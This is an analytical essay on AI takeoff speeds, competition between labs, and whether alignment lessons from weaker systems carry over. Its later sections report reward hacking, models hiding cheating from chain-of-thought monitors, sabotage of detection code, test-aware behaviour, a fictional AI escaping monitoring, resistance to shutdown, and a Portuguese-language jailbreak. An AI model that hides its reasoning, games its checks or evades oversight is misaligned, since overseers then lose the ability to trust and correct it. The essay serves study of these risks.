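Bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad described also limit the benefit. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) describes AI doing in a few minutes what used to take hours, but raising the author's overall productivity at mathematics by only about 50%, because choosing what to prove, organising the argument and understanding it still took time. If AI does its share of the work 30 times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the overall gain depends mainly on how much people still have to do.

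| Share of the work AI does | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 35% | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 7.7 times |
| 99% | 23 times |
| 100% | 30 times |

The first row matches dynomight's estimate. From there, AI could take over another 15% of the work with barely noticeable change in pace. Raising AI's share from 90% to 99% would triple the speed. A laboratory could therefore automate its research at a steady rate and see most of the acceleration near the end.

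### When software progress would accelerate by itself

Whether that acceleration would continue depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. In Forethought's 2025 analysis, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson measure this with r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates by itself.

To see why, suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time its software doubles in efficiency, twice as much research gets done per month. But the next doubling also needs more research than the last, by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

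$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\frac{1}{r} - 1}$$

If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. The table shows how long ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, would take if the first took two months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 107 months |
| 1 | The same | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 13 months |
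| 2 | 29% shorter | 7 months |

In a later model for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that r would be between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI first fully automates the research, with a central estimate of 1.2. Much of that range is below 1, where progress would slow down. They gave about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A shortage of computing power for experiments would reduce the acceleration at any given r.

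We can't tell from the smooth record of recent years which row of the table is right. Suppose the efficiency of AI software has been doubling every six months, as Forethought estimates. That is two doublings a year, so r is 1.2 if total research effort has been doubling 1.7 times a year, and 0.7 if it has been doubling 2.9 times a year. Both cases produce the same curve as long as people and rising budgets supply the effort. Once AI supplies it, progress speeds up if r is 1.2 and slows down if r is 0.7.

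The faster trend since 2024 doesn't settle the matter either, because it has other possible causes. *METR Time Horizons* links it to reinforcement learning, which developers could rapidly spend more on while it was a small part of their computing budgets. The post expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning is a large part of those budgets. Such a slowdown would mainly show that one source of growth had run out, even if it looked like evidence against an intelligence explosion.

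A forecast that has been right so far gives limited reassurance about the rest of its predictions. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and progress then accelerates dramatically. Events up to late 2026 test only the scenario's predictions for the period before AI takes over the research, while people still do much of it.

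A laboratory could get better evidence by measuring how quickly its software improves while its computing power and number of researchers stay constant. If doubling times still kept shrinking, AI's own contribution would be the most likely cause. No laboratory has had a commercial reason to keep its budget constant for long enough to measure this.

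## One leading project or a whole industry

If one laboratory's AI begins to speed up its own development, the effect on everyone else depends on whether rivals have similar systems a few weeks later or nothing comparable for years. MIRI's founders mostly pictured a single project whose AI outgrows the rest of the world. *Concrete Problems* has a more ordinary setting, in which many companies build robots, speech recognisers and advertising systems and improve them after they go wrong.

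### A seed AI and a decisive lead

Yudkowsky thought that a seed AI, the self-improving system that Bostrom considered as a starting point in *Superintelligence* (2014), might at first be less capable than a human programmer. Natural selection has no foresight and can't write software, yet it produced humans over the course of perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. An AI that was better than evolution at searching for improvements, but worse than a computer scientist, could still find many and use each one to help find the next.

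If the starting point is that low, a small team might reach it first. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* calls it puzzling that Yudkowsky seemed to expect an organisation like MIRI to beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI. He had said in 2011 that, as far as he could tell, nothing happened when governments tried to develop AI, but that this might change.

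*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's definition of his claim, "AI go FOOM", in which an AI becomes far smarter than anything else around within weeks or hours. In the most extreme version he described, there are few projects, they keep their research secret, and their designs differ so much that one AI can't use another's improvements. One project then finds a basic algorithm that the others lack. Its nearest rival may be only seven days behind. That lead makes it just over 1% more capable if ability doubles once a year, but 128 times as capable if ability doubles every day. The leader can then shut its rivals down or restrict their growth.

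*Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarises, for an online reading group, Bostrom's chapter on how a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom noted that leading technology projects had historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If a takeoff finished within that gap, the leader would have no serious competitor. He thought the project might be quite small if the necessary insights were already public and somebody only had to put them together. But the people who did the work would not necessarily control the project, because a government that saw an intelligence explosion coming might take it over.

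Christiano wrote a dissent for the same post. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group earns more by selling an invention than by hoarding it, and because the rest of the world does more research than the group can. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. By the same reckoning, a company that spends $50 billion a year would need a 200-fold rise, so the growth of AI companies has weakened this argument but not refuted it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrased another reason for doubt, which is that other projects would be only slightly less powerful than the leader and could form coalitions against it. He then argued against the skeptical view as a whole.

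A reader of Grace's post objected that an AI project doesn't have to outproduce the world if it can defeat a few armies or steal efficiently. Another brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards, though many local allies and disease helped them. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to conflict, and that a firm that grew too rich was more likely to have its assets seized than to get away with theft. The hacking results of 2026 count against his claim about conflict, but they don't show that a thief could keep what it stole once governments responded.

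### Hanson's toolmakers

Robin Hanson had been arguing against the single-project picture since 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people's inventions made further inventions possible over decades. MIRI collected his exchange with Yudkowsky in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

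Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools. It keeps the best ones secret until it is productive enough to burst out and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a head start in the most powerful technology of the century and a plan to reinvest its gains, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

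Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test. He listed "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work, among the factors that explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. That seems right, if incomplete. A better text editor saves a programmer time but doesn't improve the programmer's brain, whereas an AI might improve its own ability to think.

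Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed on what would let a leader pull away. According to Hanson's list, competitors end up further apart when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and stay closer together when information leaks or when they share standards or buy parts from one another. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list. His 2013 report illustrates the effect of leaks with two comparisons. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had produced. Early humans kept getting further ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees had no way to acquire human genes.

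Hanson expected improvements in AI to spread between projects like knowledge rather than stay put like genes. Grace quoted him as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. Yudkowsky expected a few general insights to matter enormously, and thought the returns on self-improvement would probably be large enough to produce one winner whatever else was true. But he conceded that a shared takeoff was "not completely unthinkable", partly because sharing algorithms had made open-source chess programs improve faster.

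Yudkowsky and Hanson have both since been partly right. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural-network design that most leading language models still use in some form. It was a single general insight of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. But because Google published it, others could use it immediately, and OpenAI had built its first GPT model on it a year later. Many smaller improvements in data, chips and training methods have followed, which is closer to what Hanson described.

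Leaks of knowledge between projects depend partly on what researchers want. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), noted that researchers preferred employers who let them publish, since publishing built their reputations. By 2023 OpenAI was withholding even the size of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Researchers still take what they know with them when they change jobs, but rivals can no longer expect to learn from published papers how a model was built.

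### Superintelligence without a single mind

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, developed the industry picture most fully, calling it "comprehensive AI services". AI research consists of tasks, such as proposing a design, testing it and monitoring the result, which developers can automate one at a time. AI then speeds up AI development without any system needing to rewrite itself. Eventually the services include developing new services, and together they can do anything that a general superintelligence could.

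Drexler's example of such a service is translation. A translator might benefit from knowing more history, chemistry and psychology than any human, but its task is only to turn one text into another. Training it to do this well and efficiently would direct all that knowledge to the text. He thought that people who pictured superintelligence as an agent with plans for the world had confused a system's abilities with its purpose.

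Drexler also distinguished "supercapabilities" from "superpowers". A supercapability is an ability far beyond present standards. A superpower, in Bostrom's sense, exceeds the combined ability of everyone else, so at most one agent can have it. An AI that could break into any computer of 2019 would have a superpower in 2019, but might not have one in a world where equally capable systems had spent years strengthening the defences. For the same reason, Drexler doubted that people would ever face one brilliant AI in a box with only humans outside. He expected most of the world's AI to be outside too, and thought people could use some of it to check the rest.

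Drexler acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee that power stays divided. If proprietary tools steeply accelerated progress, wide gaps could open between competitors and leave the strongest capabilities with one leader. Automated research is therefore compatible with either one leading project or a whole industry.

Some of Drexler's account describes 2026 well. Companies sell AI by the request to millions of customers with different purposes, and AI does a growing share of AI research. But the same few models now write software, prove theorems and break into networks, whereas Drexler thought the variety of AI applications was a reason to doubt that one general-purpose system would do world-class research and development.

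### What competition does to a safety method

If one careful project is going to build the first dangerous AI, safety researchers need to convince only one team. That team can use a theory that is hard to understand and slow to apply, provided nobody else is close behind. In a competitive industry, a method also has to require little enough extra time and money that people will adopt it under pressure.

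Bostrom modelled this as a race. In the version that *Superintelligence 28* describes, each team's performance is its capability minus a penalty for its safety precautions. The leader can therefore stay ahead of a rival that takes no precautions only if its penalty is smaller than its lead. Suppose the leader has a capability of 100 and the rival has 95. A safety method with a penalty of 3 leaves the leader in front, with 97, but one with a penalty of 10 drops it to 90, and the rival wins.

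*Superintelligence 28* points out that precautions must have some benefit for the team that takes them, because otherwise nobody would take any, even without competition. Whoever wins also has to live with the AI, which gives every team a reason to be careful. But that reason is weak for teams that are already confident their system is safe, and those teams need the precautions most.

The leaks that Hanson welcomed make this problem worse. Bostrom worried that publishing source code and scientific results would bring competitors so close together that none could win while using a safety method that slowed it down. He was more favourable to openness about safety techniques. A published technique also helps the leader's rivals, and if it delays every project equally, none of them loses its place.

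*Concrete Problems* suits an industry in that it sought methods any machine-learning engineer could test and use. Drexler likewise proposed interim safety guidelines that would place little burden on developers, starting with things they already did, such as testing a system on a specific task before deploying it. The danger is that an industry will adopt only the easiest measures.

Yudkowsky thought that would not be enough in either case. He compared it to dialling nine-tenths of his phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to him. He thought a shared takeoff left more room for error in one way. If one AI in a million cooperating systems had good values, people might still get a millionth of the universe's resources, which is a lot. But somebody would have to solve the technical problem for that one AI before the whole population of AIs outgrew human control.

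The MIRI agenda has elements of both views. Soares and Fallenstein warned that total control over a superintelligence could put "unprecedented power into the hands of a small few", which is a worry about a single winner. The agenda's first version also mentioned teams with incentives to cut corners, which is a worry about a race. These worries are compatible, since several teams can race and one can win. But none of the agenda's criteria for choosing problems concerns how burdensome a solution would be to use, an omission that matters much less if the only user is a project with a long lead.

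### How large the leads are

Several developers are close together on public measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the same score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about four months behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In November, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

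Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have also stayed fairly close to the leaders. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the first model of that type. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are still some months behind the best closed ones. At the rate METR has recently measured, four months of progress nearly doubles the length of task an AI can finish, which is a large commercial advantage but far smaller than a 200-fold one.

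Two results from the autumn of 2026 make it possible to compare models that the public can't use. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic posted its own refutation, and reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm on 16 October with no human input. On 23 November both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic's came first, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

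If one company had been years ahead, it should have had these results long before the other. That both had them at about the same time is good evidence that they had similar mathematical ability, and it fits Hanson's view that competitors with shared methods stay close. It is weaker evidence about the exact gap, because a company can hold a proof back until it hears that a rival is about to publish, and anyone who hears a rumour that a problem has been solved knows where to direct their computing power. Anthropic's date rules out only that its model learned the algorithm from OpenAI's release. People are also more likely to notice results that two companies reach together than results that only one has.

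Two companies are also not a whole industry. Both used internal models for their refutations or for closely related work, and outsiders can compare such models only when a company chooses to announce something. A laboratory could match its rivals in mathematics but be well ahead in automating its own research, where it has little reason to publish. Companies can also restrict access to their models and findings. After its limited release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic waited two months before offering a model of the same class for general use. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to their findings about weaknesses in cryptography. Leaks therefore seem least reliable as a way for the most dangerous knowledge to spread, though in this case two rivals had it.

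Computing power is harder to copy than an idea. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026 had about 946 megawatts of computing equipment, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Few organisations can build on that scale, and governments can decide who gets the chips. In November the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including those overseas. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. The gap between closed and open-weight models could then grow much wider even if no one had a secret insight.

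Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that a well-intentioned project would need the best researchers if algorithms mattered most, and the most computing power if hardware mattered most. The few leading companies now have plenty of both, and are perhaps a few months apart. If one of them adopted a safety method that delayed each release by six months, it could lose its place unless the others adopted the method too.

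## Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over

Even if every leading company adopted the same safety method, it would still have to work on the next model. Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about this in March 2016, three months before *Concrete Problems* came out. Christiano thought experience with learning systems would show which parts of alignment were hard. Yudkowsky (2016) replied that he was nervous about whether their disagreement would be testable "before the mission-critical stage". He worried that Christiano might expect better prediction to cure the faults of simple systems, and that even if Christiano was right, the world might end before it did.

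### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argued that people have to get alignment right the first time they run an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a failure at that level would kill everyone. He accepted that they could gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. He also thought ordinary science would solve the problem given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

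He said he would accept a sufficiently useful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing a billion people, a much looser standard than the "zero significant mistakes" of MIRI's second agenda, which he had co-written. So his pessimism no longer depended on demanding near-perfect guarantees.

He expected the information from weaker systems to fall short because nobody can train an AI by letting it do lethal things and then correcting it. Developers have to train it while it is still harmless and hope its alignment holds when it gains new options. Some problems may appear only then, and others that a patch had suppressed may return. For example, an AI can start deceiving its developers only once it is capable enough. If about half of all alignment problems appear after deception does, developers will face that half when they can no longer take good behaviour at face value.

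Researchers can try to provoke, in a laboratory, problems that would otherwise appear only in stronger systems. Yudkowsky thought this would help to the extent that they foresaw all the problems, produced them in weak systems, and found cures that still worked on strong ones. Researchers could be likely to succeed with each problem but unlikely to succeed with all of them, as with any task of many steps.

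Soares has compared the final step to choosing a dictator. You could first make Bob the mock dictator of his town and watch whether he abuses the position, but he would know that his neighbours could still throw him out. Promoting him slowly, from town to county to province, would give you more evidence, but the last promotion would still be different because nobody could demote him afterwards. Smooth progress in AI therefore doesn't answer the argument.

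### The sharp left turn

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), gave a more specific reason to expect old lessons to fail. He predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities start to work far outside the situations it trained in but its alignment does not. His main evidence was human evolution. Under natural selection, apes evolved hunger and sexual desire because these led them to leave more descendants. When humans became able to reason about leaving descendants, they didn't adopt it as their goal. They still enjoyed good food, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without having children.

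Soares argued that many kinds of training teach the same general skills, because accurate beliefs and good plans help with almost any goal. He argued that nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards those of its developers. He imagined a company whose AI follows instructions in video games, lets operators remove it from a game, and answers moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes much more general, works out that shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goals, and overrides its trained habit of accepting shutdown.

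Soares wrote that this doesn't require recursive self-improvement, since humans outstripped other animals without redesigning their own brains. It does require a leap in how general the AI is, whereas Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try would hold even if generality increased smoothly. Soares also acknowledged an "inconvenient property" of his view, which is that good behaviour before the turn is little evidence against it, so sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late.

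One commenter replied that any solution to alignment would exploit some difference between evolution and AI development, so the analogy between them can't show which proposals will fail. The commenter also asked why an AI should become coherent in pursuing its own goals before or around the time it becomes superhuman at science. Matter and energy are fundamentally the same, but learning to harness huge amounts of energy didn't let people make large amounts of matter. Good science and determined self-preservation might likewise share a structure, yet AI might develop the first long before the second, and people could use the science in the meantime.

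### What people can learn before the critical try

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepted that there will be a critical try but argued that people can learn much about alignment from earlier failures. He accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that there will be a critical try with the claim that people can't learn much before it. *AGI Ruin* explicitly allows for learning beforehand, so the disagreement is over how much that learning is worth.

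Christiano pointed out that developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increases, rather than training a weak AI and then making it brilliant in one step. He thought animal breeding was a better analogy for this than natural selection. He expected that if people had been breeding humans for friendliness all along, humans would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might break down only far beyond that range.

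He also thought researchers could study in advance how an AI might fake good behaviour. The other problems hardly matter unless researchers solve this one, and solving it lets them see the others.

He was less optimistic that companies would use these opportunities. Since they can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, he wrote, they won't have to solve it until it is too late. He thought this made the institutional problem "vastly harder" but had a smaller effect on the scientific one.

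Continuous training removes most of the leap that worried Yudkowsky, but it can't give an AI practice with a real opportunity to take over the world. That opportunity might still grow gradually. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* considers an AI that attempts a takeover with only a 10% chance of success because it expects stronger rivals later. Nine times out of ten, people would survive and get a warning. The essay adds that an AI with a 95% chance would still be in a significantly new situation. How much warning people get therefore depends on how long the AI is willing to wait, as well as on how smoothly it improves.

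### One shot at the real test

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. In its online supplement, they divide the problem into Before and After. They argue that people have to align an AI before it could kill them, and that the alignment has to carry over to the conditions after that point.

In *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier objected that the book tells readers humanity "only gets one shot at the real test" without defending the fast takeoff she thought this claim needed. She argued that people get more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She pointed out that AI had followed fairly predictable scaling laws and had spent a long time between the levels Yudkowsky labelled "village idiot" and "Einstein", a gap he once expected it to cross almost at once. Yudkowsky told her that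 his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff.

In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms defended the book with the example of an asteroid that people detect late and have only one chance to deflect, even though their experience with spacecraft is relevant. He agreed that a long period with weaker AI would help people improve at alignment. But he didn't count failures on weaker AI as extra attempts at the real task, because aligning weaker AI is easier.

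Collier withdrew part of her criticism in the discussion under Harms's post, agreeing that she shouldn't have said the argument depended on an intelligence explosion. She still thought the argument needed some radical discontinuity. She doubted that any particular level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because a takeover also depends on laboratory experiments, data, and how people and other AI systems respond. She expected a wide range of capability between AI that exceeds human experts and AI that can defeat everyone, and thought people could act while systems were in that range.

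They also disagreed about Sable, the book's fictional AI, which works out how to escape when its developers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight. Collier thought Sable suddenly gained a new ability and a new desire. A defender of the book answered that earlier models in the story had similar thoughts but weren't capable enough to act on them. Another commenter pointed out that Sable also develops a new way of thinking that both defeats the company's monitoring and makes Sable more capable. That is a jump, but the commenter added that an update could break the monitoring without making the AI more capable.

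This last point is the strongest support for Yudkowsky and Soares, because it means a safeguard can fail without a sudden jump in ability. In a real example from the book, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse dangerous requests, and in 2024 users found that asking in Portuguese helped them get round the training, though the chatbots had not become suddenly more intelligent. But Collier is right that the book's title claims too much. If a safeguard may fail without warning, we have good reason to think everyone could die, but this is far from showing that everyone will. She said she would have agreed with a book that called the chance unacceptably high.

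### How laboratories adopted the incremental premise

OpenAI described a change in its thinking in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company used to picture the arrival of AGI as "a discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, it handled GPT-2 with far more caution than the model seemed to need, and at first didn't release it. It now expects the first AGI to be one of many systems, each somewhat more useful than the one before. It thinks people make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

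The wording commits OpenAI to less than this may suggest, because it doesn't specify how large the steps between systems will be or how quickly they will come. In the same statement, OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and says it is "not yet proven" that more intelligent AI can help align superintelligence. The company had already written, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that it would significantly change its deployment plans if the balance of risks and benefits shifted. OpenAI also seems to have edited the passage about GPT-2. The current text refers to "outsized caution", while a version that thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* uses "disproportionate", which sounds more critical.

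*A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, a signed piece on MIRI's website, objects that a continuous transition can still be extremely fast, and that being able to predict a dangerous situation doesn't make it safe. It interprets OpenAI as expecting centuries of change within a few years. This slightly overstates OpenAI's text, which predicts that a change of that size will *begin* within a few years, but the objection holds either way.

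In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues list "approximate continuity" among the assumptions behind their plan, meaning that general capabilities won't make large jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort increase relatively gradually. They explicitly assume nothing about progress per year, and they find it plausible that AI will automate research and leave people "very little calendar time" to notice and react to problems.

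They conclude from this assumption that they can test their approach as they go, and that it needs to cover only the next several steps up in scale. They leave new risks from superintelligence for later. They write that people can't wait for severe harms to happen before deciding how to prevent them, so they don't propose to learn about these by trial and error.

The assumption of approximate continuity covers only what AI can do. Testing as you go also requires the AI's faults, and the methods that control them, to change gradually, and the Portuguese example shows that they may not. Someone could therefore accept everything Shah and colleagues assume about capability and still expect a safeguard to fail between one step and the next.

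By September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sounded less confident. In *An Alien Mind*, he called generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment, because smarter AI works in situations less and less like its training (Pachocki, 2026). He expected further jumps in capability at least as large as those of the previous three years, and thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also wrote that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation and probably won't develop one soon without help from stronger AI. MIRI had wanted this kind of theory before anyone built such systems.

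### Ten years of reward hacking

Reward hacking is the best test of whether lessons carry over, because *Concrete Problems* predicted it would get worse and researchers have watched it since. In December 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a case in OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. An agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there without finishing the race, crashing into other boats and catching fire. On average it scored about 20% more than human players.

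One remedy they suggested was to have people judge the agent's behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried this in 2017, and a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that helped people judge depth. Human feedback later became a standard way to train chatbots, so the general remedy carried over to much larger systems, but nothing as simple as those lines helps a person check a long computer program. By 2023 OpenAI had written that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence", because people can't reliably supervise AI much smarter than they are.

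Language models that reason in writing offered another remedy. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A second model that read the first model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, caught 95% of its systematic cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. But when the researchers penalised the first model for thinking about cheating, it learned to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning and went on cheating. *AGI Ruin* had warned in general terms that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

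Developers could therefore read the reasoning as long as they didn't train on it, and OpenAI tried to follow that rule. But Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this kind of monitoring less and less. Newer models mix their reasoning with messages that developers do have to supervise, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. The remedy worked on several generations of models and is now weakening. People have had time to notice, as someone who expected gradual progress might have hoped, but they don't yet have a replacement.

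Reward hacking can also lead to wider misbehavior, which the boat example did not show. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating was possible. As it learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-like conversations, but it remained misaligned on some tasks where it acted as an agent.

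The most surprising remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%, possibly because it no longer learned to associate cheating with bad behaviour in general. It is hard to see how researchers could have discovered this by studying a weaker system such as a boat-racing agent.

Related work suggests that such effects may not be stable. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once. This reversal depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data, and after the researchers evened out the lengths, models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues,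 2026) compared 8 models and 13 training sets and found that models with similar overall misalignment scores could misbehave in very different ways. The overall score may therefore fall from one model to the next while a particular fault gets worse.

In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
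|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The two models that are strongest overall cheat least, which counts against the idea that reward hacking must get worse as AI improves. Pachocki likewise writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Some remedies have evidently kept working as models became more capable, at least against cheating that people know how to detect. But not every model benefits from them, and Google's two models differ almost eightfold in how much they cheat.

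A low rate of cheating by one agent may also be a poor guide to how a group will behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Sumer Vaid (November 2026) reported 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

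If 256 agents each had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one would cheat would be 87%, and Vaid's results suggest that others could then copy it. This calculation is only illustrative, because Vaid and Gray Swan used different tasks. But it shows how a method can work well on single agents and fail when a company runs hundreds of them together, even if no agent has become smarter.

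The 2016 forecast was therefore right about the problem, and people saw a small version of it years before it mattered. The remedies have a more mixed record, since each worked for a while or in some settings and then needed repair. Engineers expect this from iteration, which works as long as failures are survivable and visible. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that limited internal use of a new model had revealed failures its tests had missed, and that it had paused access until it improved the tests and safeguards.

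### Models that recognise a test

It is becoming harder to assume that a model's problems will be visible in testing. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from ordinary use. Given one example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. People did better, at 92%, but AI has improved a great deal since then.

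A model that recognises tests could behave well only during them. In September 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that matters to a task. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests unlike those in its training, suggesting that the training carried over well. But the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. Schoen and colleagues could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

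This is a weak form of the failure that Yudkowsky feared, and *Concrete Problems* described nothing like it. Christiano was right that researchers would be able to study it before it was lethal. The finding also weakens the other evidence that lessons from weaker systems carry over, since a very low cheating rate could be partly due to the same awareness. Researchers can make tests more realistic, but even a realistic test cannot give an AI a real chance to take over.

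### Using AI to find the remedies

If AI progress speeds up, people may be unable to keep repairing their safety methods unless AI does much of the work. Shah and colleagues say their approach may involve this, and OpenAI has made it a priority. In the response to OpenAI on MIRI's website, the author, who does not speak for all of MIRI, objects that an AI able to solve alignment may also be able to cause a catastrophe, and that nobody knows how far apart those two levels of ability are.

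The first results are encouraging for well-defined problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents work as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. They carried out the loop that Amodei described in 2016 with much less human labour.

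This approach works because each failure comes with a measurement, so the agents can try many methods and keep those that lower the score. But the score doesn't show whether a method will work on a much larger model, or whether a model has only learned to pass the test. Soares and Fallenstein thought in 2014 that people could safely delegate problems they already understood, and these ten seem to be problems of that kind.

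Judging research is harder for AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, random guessing would typically score within about five points of 50%, so 60% is only modest evidence of any skill. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, although it cheated least in Gray Swan's tests and broke into the UK's hardest simulated network in every run.
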